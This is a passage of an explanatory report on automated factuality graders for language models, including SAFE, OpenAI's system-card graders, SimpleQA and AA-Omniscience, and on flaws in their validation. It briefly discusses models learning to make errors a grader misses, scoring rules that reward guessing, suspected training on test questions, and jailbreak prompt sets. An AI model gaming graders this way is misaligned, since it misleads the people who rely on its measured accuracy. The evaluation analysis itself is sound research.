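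Wikipedia also contains mistakes and contradictions. Its pages disagreed on whether Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See in 2008 or 2009, so a grader could pass or fail either year depending on the passage it retrieved. Audits have since found many more contradictions of this kind. FActScore also used a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 1 April 2023. This makes its results repeatable, but true claims about later events fail, and claims that have since gone out of date still pass.

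Google's results are more current and cover many more sources, some of them unreliable. They also change, so the same biography might get a different score next month. If SAFE finds both the newspaper report and the travel blog about the bridge, its language model has to choose between their dates. VeriScore instead treats a claim as unsupported if some results support it and others contradict it.

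*FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) instead uses probabilities to weigh conflicting evidence. Each claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and each retrieved passage with a 99% chance, which a user can lower for less reliable sources. A language model estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts the claim and the other passages. An algorithm combines these estimates, and a claim counts as supported if its final probability is above 50%.

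In their example, one passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. Ignoring the 1% chance that a passage is wrong, the weight for "true" is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the weight for "false" is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability that the claim is true is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 0.31. Including the 1% chance raises it to 0.32, so the claim still fails. A third passage doesn't mention the claim but contradicts the second passage. Adding it weakens the evidence against the claim and raises the claim's probability to 0.59.

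The method is clearer than leaving the choice to a language model, but it can count the same mistake twice. Suppose the travel blog supports 1931 with probability 0.8 and the newspaper contradicts it with probability 0.9, which again gives 0.32. If a second blogger has copied the date from the first, the same calculation gives about 0.64, and the wrong date passes. FactReasoner removes duplicate passages, but not copied errors that have been reworded. Real conflicts may also be too rare for the method to make much difference, at least on ordinary questions. In Song and colleagues' sample, only 7 of 320 claims had both supporting and contradicting results.

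Marinescu and colleagues report that FactReasoner often did better than FActScore's and VeriScore's prompts, and that it correctly identified considerably more supported claims. Only one of their five datasets, a set of ChatGPT biographies, had human labels. On the other four, accepting more claims could equally mean that FactReasoner was lenient.

### What SAFE's validation can show

SAFE's developers compared its verdicts with human labels on about 16,000 facts, and the two agreed 72% of the time. The developers reviewed 100 of the disagreements and concluded that SAFE was right in 76. SAFE was also about 20 times cheaper than human annotators, and the developers' paper said language models can achieve "superhuman rating performance". VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* quotes Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI hype, objecting that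 "superhuman" here might mean only "better than an underpaid crowd worker". Showing more than that would require comparing SAFE with expert fact-checkers.

The annotators were probably better than Marcus assumed. Song and colleagues note that SAFE's developers tested its accuracy only on FActScore's biographies, so the labels most likely came from the freelancers Min and colleagues had hired. These freelancers listed fact-checking as a skill, passed a two-hour qualification test and earned $15 to $25 an hour. When two of them labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the model that wrote it.

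If these are the same labels, the comparison has a more serious problem, because the annotators checked claims against Wikipedia while SAFE searched the web. The claim about Wardere's memoir is unsupported by Wikipedia but supported by the web, so both verdicts are correct. A reviewer who checks the open web would still count it as a win for SAFE. Some of the 76 wins may therefore come from Google's wider coverage rather than better judgment.

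Reviewing only disagreements also misses every case where SAFE and the annotators made the same mistake. Out of 1,000 facts, they would agree on 720. SAFE would be right in about 213 of the 280 disagreements, and the annotators in at most 67. Their overall accuracy depends on the 720 verdicts nobody reviewed.

| Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong | SAFE's accuracy | Annotators' accuracy (at most) |
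|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 79% |
| 10% | 86% | 72% |
| 20% | 79% | 64% |

SAFE stays about 15 points ahead in every row, so the review is reasonable evidence that SAFE did better than these annotators, by whatever standard the reviewers applied. But it can't show how accurate SAFE is. The annotators and SAFE are quite likely to share mistakes when they rely on related sources. If the wrong date for the bridge spread from Wikipedia to other websites, both would accept it. Also checking a random sample of the verdicts they agreed on would have given an estimate of how often this happens. The second opinions in the TREC study had the same gap.

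### Wrong labels in the tests for checkers

*Verifying the Verifiers* applies a similar review to the datasets used to test support checkers. The researchers ran four large models with SAFE's prompt on 1,749 labelled examples and kept those where at least one model disagreed with the human label. Three judge models then removed examples where the dissenting model's reasoning was poor, and people inspected the remaining 344.

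| Finding | Examples | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| The label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The example was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

The model was clearly wrong in only a fifth of these disagreements. Many of the ambiguous examples depend on background knowledge or incomplete context. In one, a claim about a football club called "United" was supported only if the reader knew that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Others depend on rounding, such as whether a document that gives a figure of 1,000.3 supports a claim of 1,000. In the first round, two inspectors agreed on just 52% of the examples.

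Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples moved the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model, which Godbole and Jia call Bespoke-7B, from second place to fifth out of nine, and OpenAI's o1 from third to second. On the ambiguous examples alone, with their original labels, o1 had a macro-F1 of 9.4 out of 100 and MiniCheck had 30.9, both lower than random guessing would usually score.

The researchers suggest that o1 and similar models did so badly because the datasets label unclear cases in different ways. How the examples were selected probably explains more of the result. An example could enter the ambiguous set only if a large model had disagreed with its label, so other large models were likely to disagree with it too. The same selection may have exaggerated MiniCheck's fall. A wrong label stays in the data if all four large models agree with it, and a small checker that gives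 the right answer then loses a point. The researchers left those four models out of the ranking to avoid bias, but o1 may well make many of the same mistakes. Nobody inspected the other 1,405 labels, so the share of bad examples is at least 16%.

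## OpenAI's web-browsing grader for ChatGPT answers

OpenAI uses graders that work much like SAFE to measure how often its models get facts wrong. It publishes the results in system cards, which report the tests a company ran on a new model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two grading procedures, one for prompts that resemble everyday ChatGPT use and one for public test questions.

For the ChatGPT test, OpenAI gave its models prompts representative of real conversations and let them search the web. A language model with web access then extracted the factual claims from each answer and looked for minor and major errors. The figures below come from OpenAI's chart. The model gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers, replaced o3, and the faster gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o.

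| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column shows whether a model lowered its error rate just by making fewer claims. That doesn't seem to be the main reason for gpt-5-thinking, which made nearly as many correct claims as o3. Its figures work out to about one wrong claim for every three answers, yet only one answer in 21 had a major error, so most of its mistakes must have been minor or concentrated in a few answers. The major-error rate depends heavily on how the grader separates minor from major errors, and OpenAI doesn't define either term when it reports these results.

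For the public questions, which came from LongFact and FActScore, o3 graded the answers. It listed the claims in each answer, then checked them in batches of ten by browsing the web and marked each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI reports that o3 made over five times as many factual errors as gpt-5-thinking, both with and without web access. Because o3 graded both its own answers and gpt-5-thinking's, any bias toward its own would have narrowed this gap.

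### The published grading prompts

OpenAI printed both of o3's prompts in full. In the prompt for listing claims, OpenAI instructs the grader to write self-contained sentences with the pronouns replaced, skip anything fictional, and list a repeated claim only once. In the prompt's example, a two-sentence answer about Barack Obama yields six claims, including that he is an attorney and that he served as president from 2009 to 2017. These instructions address several faults that Song and colleagues found in SAFE. The relevance rule is also looser than SAFE's, because a claim's subject only has to be related to something in the question. It would probably keep the construction dates of Castello Maniace, which SAFE's filter removed.

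The checking prompt gives the grader the question, the whole answer and up to ten claims. The grader may run three searches per claim and is asked to give its sources. To mark a claim false, it has to explain how the evidence contradicts both the claim and the original answer, so a chatbot doesn't lose points when the claim-listing step garbles its answer. The prompt has no similar rule for when that step corrects a chatbot's mistake, as in the example from *DecMetrics*, so the corrected claim passes.

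The "unsure" label probably affects the scores more. The prompt reserves "false" for claims that the evidence contradicts, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it counts the unsure ones. If they don't count as errors, a model can invent something that no web page discusses without lowering its score. For example, the claim that the Harlow Street Bridge is the longest in the county is false, but a grader that finds no page about it should answer "unsure". SAFE would have failed that claim, but it would also have failed a true claim that nobody had written about online, which OpenAI's grader wouldn't mark false.

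Whether unsettled claims count as errors can change a score enormously. In the sample that people judged for VeriScore, the search results contradicted 3% of the claims and left 42% unsettled, so the error rate was 3% if only contradicted claims counted as errors and 45% if unsettled claims counted too. A grader that opens web pages should settle more claims than one that reads only snippets, but counting only contradictions will still give a much lower error rate than also counting claims that lack support.

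### What 75% agreement can show

To validate the grader for the ChatGPT test, OpenAI had people independently assess claims that the grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did, which "gave us confidence" in using it.

The word "independently" suggests that the people didn't see the grader's verdicts, so anchoring is less of a concern than in some of the citation studies. But OpenAI doesn't report how many claims they assessed, what expertise they had, or how often the grader was right when they disagreed with it. SAFE's developers did at least publish that last figure, 76 out of 100. OpenAI also doesn't give separate false pass and false fail rates. And because people saw only the claims the grader had extracted, their review couldn't reveal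 errors in claims the grader had missed.

The 25% disagreement rate is more than five times the 4.5% error rate that the grader reported for gpt-5-thinking. Suppose people had assessed 1,000 of that model's claims, chosen at random, and disagreed with the grader on 250. The grader would have rejected about 45 of the 1,000, so at least 205 of the disagreements would be claims that the grader accepted and the people rejected. If the people were right about one in five of those, the grader would have missed 41 errors, nearly as many as it reported.

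The real sample was probably quite different from this scenario, in which people reject more than a fifth of the claims, over four times as many as the grader. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that the grader caught more errors, unless most of the people's rejections were wrong. More likely, the sample contained far more errors than gpt-5-thinking's answers do, perhaps because it came from weaker models or because OpenAI chose difficult claims. If so, the 75% agreement rate can't be applied to ordinary answers, because agreement depends on the mix of good and bad claims.

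A grader that rejected only 4.5% of the claims can't have wrongly rejected more than that, but it could have missed any number of errors among the other 95.5%. As with SAFE, reviewing the disagreements between the grader and people can't reveal errors that both missed, and OpenAI reports that the people caught fewer errors than the grader did.

It is also a weakness that the developer settled the disputes about its own grader. I wouldn't

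 call the conclusion self-serving, however, because a grader that catches more errors makes OpenAI's models look worse. An outside reviewer who didn't know which verdict came from the grader would be more convincing. The 75% also concerns only whether claims were factual. OpenAI reports no test of how well the grader separates major errors from minor ones, and the comparison of 4.8% with 22.0% depends on that.

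### When a comparison between models survives

OpenAI uses these figures mainly to compare its models, and a comparison can hold despite many grading errors if they affect both models equally. If the grader missed half of each model's errors, the real rates would be 9% for gpt-5-thinking and about 25% for o3, so gpt-5-thinking's rate would still be 65% lower. If the grader wrongly rejected the same small share of both models' true claims, the ratio between the rates would change, but gpt-5-thinking would still have the lower one.

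Unequal grading errors are more of a problem, but to reverse the result for gpt-5-thinking and o3, the grader would need to catch o3's errors almost three times as often as gpt-5-thinking's, for example 90% of them against 30%. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that gpt-5-thinking was more accurate than o3 on these prompts. The lead of gpt-5-main over GPT-4o is much less certain. If the grader caught 80% of GPT-4o's errors and 60% of gpt-5-main's, both models would have a true error rate of about 16%.

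The 2025 TREC results showed that graders can be this uneven. A newer model's remaining errors could be harder for OpenAI's grader to catch, because the model no longer makes the errors that a quick search exposes.

A grader with web access may accept a wrong answer because it read the same inaccurate page as the model. For example, if both rely on a travel blog that wrongly dates a bridge to 1931, the grader will mark 1931 correct. As a model gets better at finding the top search results, it will agree with the grader more often, even when those results are wrong.

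Training could also be a cause, because a model rewarded for passing a grader can learn to make the kinds of mistakes that the grader misses. OpenAI writes in the GPT-5 card that it used an automated score for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, as a reward in training, but it doesn't say whether it did the same with its factuality grader. If it did, the comparison with o3 would be weaker evidence.

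### Changing figures for the same model

Later reports show how much a measured hallucination rate depends on the test. According to Aigazine, a small news site, OpenAI's December 2025 card for GPT-5.2 reported that 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong and 7.3% of its answers had a major error. Four months earlier, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. An update to the model is unlikely to have lowered the first rate and raised the second, so OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the way it counted claims.

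The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) cites a third figure for GPT-5 Thinking, 16.8%, from Mashable. It also says that GPT-5.2's rate drops with web browsing, so these are probably results without browsing.

| Measure | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims (Aigazine) | 1.1% | 0.8% | 27% |
| Answers with a major error (Aigazine) | 7.3% | 5.8% | 21% |
| "Hallucinations" (Mashable) | 16.8% | 10.9% | 35% |

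GPT-5.2 did better on all three measures, so the order of the models is more trustworthy than any single rate.

In 2026 OpenAI moved toward prompts likely to cause errors. *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for that August's ChatGPT update, uses three sets of prompts: conversations that rely heavily on facts, conversations in which users had reported an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A grader with web access again counts both wrong claims and answers with at least one error. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced, on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut errors by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and by about 30% on the other two sets.

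OpenAI warns that these rates don't describe ordinary use. Hard prompts have an advantage for comparing models, because a few wrongly rejected claims make less difference when real errors are common. But the card's account of the test includes no new figure for the grader's agreement with people.

### Errors that users have flagged

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) measures factual errors using only conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing them. OpenAI has the new model answer, then reports whether the answer contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often.

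A user's report of an error can serve as the grader's reference. If a user has told ChatGPT that the Harlow Street Bridge opened in 1932, not 1931, the grader mainly has to check whether a new answer says 1931. This is closer to matching a gold answer than to checking a whole reply against the web, and judges are much better at it. The test can also include errors that users noticed but the web-browsing grader would have missed.

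If the new answer wrongly gives 1930, it doesn't repeat the flagged error, so the new error can show up only in the count of all errors. That count still depends on the grader finding a good source. An answer that leaves out the date also avoids the flagged error, whether or not it helps the user.

Users can also be wrong. Someone who trusts the misprinted leaflet might flag the correct date, 1932, as an error, and a model that gave 1932 again would then seem to repeat the error. OpenAI doesn't describe any check on the users' reports. The reports also cover only the mistakes that people notice, which probably leaves out many convincing errors about unfamiliar subjects.

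The choice of conversations may also favor new models. Conversations are in the set because an older model made mistakes in them, which puts that model at a disadvantage. OpenAI makes this point in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) about a set of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. It expected older models to do worse on the set because attackers had designed the prompts to defeat those models. If some of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.5, the same effect could explain part of GPT-5.6 Sol's result. This would fit the small drop in errors overall and the larger drop in flagged conversations, but so would real progress on the mistakes that users report.

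The July card includes a separate forecast of how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in ChatGPT. OpenAI played down an increase in fabricated facts in that forecast, partly because the judge for that category "is known to have lower precision". Results that favor a new model call for the same caution, but OpenAI does not report the precision of its factuality grader.

OpenAI repeated the test with flagged conversations for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged errors, especially when it had little time to reason. OpenAI kept the test in two October cards, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

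The launch announcement for Astra also included a hallucination rate, which changed twice in about a day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, traced the changes through archived copies of the page. Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, while GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the original figures and about a fifth in the temporary ones.

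OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. A few points would be most of a 4.2% rate. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. Without that number, outsiders can't work out how much of the change could be due to chance.

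### How Google DeepMind and Anthropic test for similar errors

Google DeepMind has published much more than OpenAI about its judges' mistakes. Readers can calculate how often each FACTS Grounding judge accepted ungrounded answers. The results are poor, but they help readers decide how far to trust the leaderboard. OpenAI's single agreement figure doesn't allow the same calculation, so its grader could be better or worse than DeepMind's judges.

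Google DeepMind's task is also easier to validate, because its judges and human labellers work from the same supplied document, whereas two people who search the web for the same claim may find different pages. OpenAI's grader is meant to check whether a claim is true, which is usually what a ChatGPT user wants to know, but the right verdict is harder to establish.

Anthropic tests for factual hallucinations and input hallucinations separately, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The names suggest that the first are errors about the world and the second are errors about material the model has been given. A web-browsing grader could easily mix up the two. It can search the web to check when a bridge opened, but it needs a user's contract to check an answer about what that contract contains.

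## SimpleQA: short answers marked against a stored answer

SimpleQA, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024, consists of short questions with stored answers, so the grader doesn't have to search the web for the right answer. For example, the stored answer to the question of who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 is Michio Sugeno. The model under test answers from parametric knowledge, and a judge compares its answer with the stored one. This is much easier than checking a long reply, but a true answer is still marked incorrect if the stored answer is wrong or the judge fails to recognize that the two match.

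### How OpenAI chose the questions

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how human annotators wrote SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time. For example, annotators couldn't ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. They had to ask which city or which company. They also had to link to a web page that supported the answer, and to drop any question that four OpenAI models all answered correctly.

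A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the annotators' sources came from at least two websites.

As a final check, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions. ChatGPT graded these answers and failed 56 of them. The researchers read all 56 to find out why.

| Why the answer failed | Answers |
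|---|---|
| The question or the gold answer was faulty | 28 |
| The judge was wrong | 15 |
| The annotator's answer was incomplete | 7 |
| The annotator contradicted their own source | 6 |

Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty. Some are ambiguous, such as those that ask for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air. For others, good sources disagree, as History.com and Wikipedia do about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. A few have two right answers, such as the question that asks what year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition, since it appeared in both 2014 and 2015.

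The true figure is probably higher because this check, like the review of SAFE's disagreements, misses any mistake that all three annotators share. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the questions, so they could easily have relied on the same page.

### Three verdicts

The judge marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's prompt uses examples to explain the boundaries between these grades, and Google DeepMind changed some of these boundaries in SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. The table shows how the two prompts treat some borderline answers. Most of the examples concern the names of Barack Obama's daughters, Malia and Sasha.

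| Gold answer | Model's answer | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120k | 124k | Correct | Incorrect (accepted range: 118k to 122k) |
| 120k | Around 100k | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| Michelle Obama | Michelle | Correct | Correct |
| Malia and Sasha | Their full names, the short forms and their birthdays | Correct | Correct |
| Malia and Sasha | Malia and Sasha, but the model is not sure | Correct | Correct |
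| Malia and Sasha | Three possible pairs of names, one of them right | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| Malia and Sasha | Malia | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Malia and Sasha | Malia, and the model is not sure about the other | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| Malia and Sasha | Malia, Sasha and Susan | Incorrect | Incorrect |

The answer with "Susan" fails because a third daughter contradicts the gold answer. A false addition on another subject would usually pass, since the judge can check it only against the question and the gold answer.

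OpenAI's prompt isn't entirely consistent either. It requires a number to be right to the last significant figure of the gold answer, but one of its examples accepts a height of 1.75 when the gold answer is 1.73 m.

The third verdict separates models that guess from models that decline to answer. In OpenAI's 2024 results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered fewer correctly (28.9%), but also far fewer incorrectly (36.1%), because it declined to answer the rest.

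To combine the verdicts, OpenAI uses an F-score. If c answers are correct, i are incorrect and n are not attempted, then

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

The F-score can reward guessing even when a model is much less than 50% sure, which is the threshold Wei and colleagues give. Answering a question instead of declining it always adds 1 to the denominator. If the guess has a probability p of being right, it adds 2p to the numerator on average, so the score rises whenever p is greater than F/2. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore gains, on average, from any guess with a better than 20% chance of being right.

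OpenAI did no formal study of the judge's accuracy. Wei and colleagues read 300 verdicts, 100 of each kind, and disagreed with two.

### What SimpleQA Verified changed

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced the benchmark to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. They reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score after each step, which gives some idea of that step's effect.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
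|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Remove questions that share a source or closely resemble another | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance the topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Remove or correct questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Add accepted ranges to numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
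| Remove questions that all the leading models got right | 1,000 | 55.6% |

Most of the discarded questions had nothing wrong with them. For example, SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, of which only one was needed. Only 145 questions were discarded because their sources conflicted or their wording was ambiguous.

Those 145 were 12% of the 1,218 questions left at that stage, about four times OpenAI's estimate of 3%. Part of the difference arises because Haas and colleagues, when choosing among similar questions, preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all failed. A question with a wrong gold answer looks hard by this test, because correct answers to it are marked wrong. But even if all of the roughly 120 faulty questions implied by OpenAI's estimate had survived the earlier steps, they would have made up only 10% of the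 1,218, so either Haas and colleagues also applied a stricter standard or OpenAI's estimate was too low.

To find weaknesses in the judge, the researchers had it grade each answer ten times with a high degree of randomness, then read the answers on which its verdicts varied most. Its verdicts often varied when a model added extra information, gave an approximate number, said that the information didn't exist, or avoided a direct answer. This method finds cases where the judge is inconsistent, but it would miss a mistake that the judge makes every time.

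Under the new prompt, the judge is meant to consider only the part of a reply that answers the question. A reply that mentions several candidates counts as not attempted unless it settles on one. Numerical gold answers now include an accepted range. Counts up to 50 usually have to match exactly, while the range is usually about 1% either way for medium-sized numbers and about 5% for very large ones. For a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, the gold answer is 8,282. The old judge failed a model's answer of 8,333, and the new one passes it.

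The ranges can also let real mistakes pass. The gold answer for the length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour is 105 km, and the range is 103 to 107 km. One model replied that the organizers had shortened the race to 103 km because of extreme heat. That answer now passes, although a cycling historian might well call it wrong.

### Better answers or better grading?

Adding the ranges alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.9 points, or about 20 answers. Since the questions stayed the same, this is the clearest measure of how much the grading rules matter. Dealing with conflicting sources raised the score by 2.5 points, but not all of that gain comes from better gold answers, because the step also changed the set of questions. Haas and colleagues don't report the separate effect of the new rules for hedging and extra information, or how often either version of the judge agrees with people.

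The last step, removing easy questions, lowered the score by 2.8 points and cancelled most of these gains. Gemini 2.5 Pro finally scored only half a point higher than on the original benchmark, and the average change across 13 models was close to zero. A reader who saw only the final scores could conclude that the corrections had made no difference.

GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored significantly lower on the new set, by 3.5 to 4.4 points. The failures of three models determined which questions stayed in the set, and those models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the direct predecessor of the two Claude 4 models. The drops probably reflect that selection more than what these models know.

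A model's willingness to answer also has a large effect on scores. The research group Epoch AI runs the benchmark itself, and its page *SimpleQA Verified* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions when given no further instructions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI added an instruction not to abstain and retired its older scores.

### Near the top of the scale

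A judge's rare mistakes matter more as models improve, because they make up a larger share of the answers it fails. In OpenAI's check with the third annotator, who was nearly always right, the judge wrongly failed 15 of about 959 right answers (1.6%), but those 15 made up 27% of all the answers it failed. At the same error rate, only about 1% of GPT-4o's failed answers in 2024 would have been grading mistakes, because GPT-4o got so many questions wrong.

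Faulty gold answers have the same effect. The next table shows estimated results for 1,000 SimpleQA questions, based on OpenAI's figures of 28 faulty questions and a 1.6% false fail rate. The estimates assume that true answers to faulty questions always fail and that false answers never pass.

| Answers that are really true | Real mistakes | True answers failed because of a faulty question | True answers failed by the judge's mistake | Score |
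|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 14 | 8 | 47.8% |
| 90% | 100 | 25 | 14 | 86.1% |
| 98% | 20 | 27 | 15 | 93.8% |

Real mistakes make up 96% of the weakest model's failures but only about a third of the strongest model's. A developer who studied the strongest model's failures to find gaps in its knowledge would mostly find problems with the test. Small score differences between models this strong would also be weak evidence that one is more accurate, since it might lead only because the judge is more likely to accept its style of answering.

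On these assumptions, a model that answered every question truthfully would score about 96%. A higher score would suggest that the model had learned the gold answers, including the wrong ones. Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on the questions from SimpleQA Verified.

Haas and colleagues found that models with web search get nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified, since they can look up the pages the annotators used. Without search, scores were still well short of perfect at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) reported an accuracy of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At that level, most failures are still real mistakes by the model.

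### FACTS Parametric

FACTS Parametric, the part of Google DeepMind's FACTS suite that tests knowledge without search, uses a similar design with 2,104 questions. Cheng and colleagues started with questions that many people ask and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, propose an answer to each. They kept a question only if a Wikipedia page among the search results supported that answer and five openly available models all failed to give it.

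Three people then checked each answer and discarded or corrected any that reliable sources disputed. This is more checking than SimpleQA's questions received, but it is less independent, because these annotators could see the proposed answer, which may have biased them towards it. OpenAI's second annotator had to find the answer without help. Some of the questions are also less precise than SimpleQA's. One reads "cristian mijares record", and its gold answer, 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws, is correct only until the boxer fights again.

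Gemini 2.5 Pro is also the judge. Cheng and colleagues added a fourth verdict, "unknown", for when the judge can't tell whether an answer matches. They average three verdicts on each answer, which reduces only random errors. A mixed panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4 ranked the models in the same order, so the choice of judge seems to matter little for the ranking. Cheng and colleagues describe the judge's accuracy as high but give no figure, so Gemini 3 Pro's leading score of 76.4%, from December 2025, is hard to adjust for grading errors.

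### AA-Omniscience

The company Artificial Analysis runs a harder test of the same kind, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, software and other fields. GPT-5 wrote the questions and gold answers from authoritative sources, then filtered and revised them, and people reviewed the results.

The judge can also mark an answer as partially correct, meaning accurate but not at the right level of detail. For example, if the gold answer for the heating value of coal coke is 24.8, "25" is partially correct. Software versions must match exactly, so "1.5" is incorrect if the gold answer is "1.5.0".

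Much of the judge's prompt comes from SimpleQA, including the example that accepts 1.75 for 1.73 m. Two other examples in the prompt are hard to reconcile. One accepts "100.2 million" as correct when a company earned "100 million", but the other counts "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the profit was "28" million. A judge could reasonably grade a similar case either way.

The main score is

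100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

where c answers are correct, p partially correct and i incorrect, and a is the number of questions the model declined. A wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, so guessing pays only if the model is more than 50% sure. This removes the incentive to make long-shot guesses that SimpleQA's F-score creates. But a model that declined every question would get 0, which would have put it fourth of 36 models in November 2025.

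Artificial Analysis has since replaced the question set. Its description of its methods, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, lists 3,000 questions in version 1.1, from October 2026. The company removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones, and updated those that were ambiguous or had errors, though it doesn't give the number of errors. Removing easy questions tends to raise the share of faulty ones among those that remain, so the corrections were especially necessary.

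Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. These figures imply that about 12% of its answers are incorrect and the other 9% are partially correct or not attempted. It therefore gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate on this measure, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge.

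### Checking whether two answers are equivalent

Artificial Analysis also publishes the grading prompts for its other tests with stored answers. For Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, the judge extracts the final answer from the reply, then compares it with the gold answer. The prompt forbids the judge to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. Some of the test's gold answers are wrong, so a judge that follows these instructions will fail correct answers to those questions, though judges don't always follow their instructions.

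The prompt for AA-LCR, a test of questions about long documents, requires only that the reply be "consistent with" the official answer. This standard is looser because an incomplete answer can be consistent with a complete one. A third prompt, which OpenAI wrote for mathematics, is stricter and allows only trivial simplifications. Under this prompt, "64" and "64 square feet" count as equivalent, but 3245/5 and 649 do not, although they are equal.

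The judge for AA-Omniscience has changed twice in a year. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human grading more closely than three other models did, but they published no agreement rate. Gemini 3 Flash replaced it, and since August 2026 the judge has been GPT-5.6 Luna, which also grades Humanity's Last Exam and AA-LCR. Artificial Analysis chose Luna for those two tests by comparing it with human judgment on them, but gave no figures. It describes no such comparison for AA-Omniscience, where the judge must choose among four verdicts instead of two.

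In September 2026 the company also corrected the gold answers to 16 of AA-LCR's 100 questions.

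## Experiments that alter the answer or the reference on purpose

Researchers can study how a judge handles wrong gold answers by creating them on purpose, which is easier than waiting for somebody to notice existing errors. If they change the stored opening date of the Harlow Street Bridge from 1932 to 1950, a judge that follows the gold answer should pass "1950" and fail "1932". Researchers can also alter the reply. Putting a wrong date into a correct reply should lower its score, and rewording the reply without changing its meaning should not change the score.

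In each case the right verdict follows from how the researchers built the example, so nobody has to label it. This is an advantage because many human labels have turned out to be wrong. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which introduces a test set of inserted errors, adds that models' own errors are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to label, whereas researchers know exactly where an inserted error is.

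### Swapping the gold answer

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) added a second, wrong gold answer to questions from four existing datasets. GPT-4o wrote one reply to match each gold answer, and the judges graded both replies against both gold answers. For example, the original gold answer to a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* is the tiger Shere Khan, and the swapped one is the actor Bing Russell.

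| Gold answer | Reply | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |

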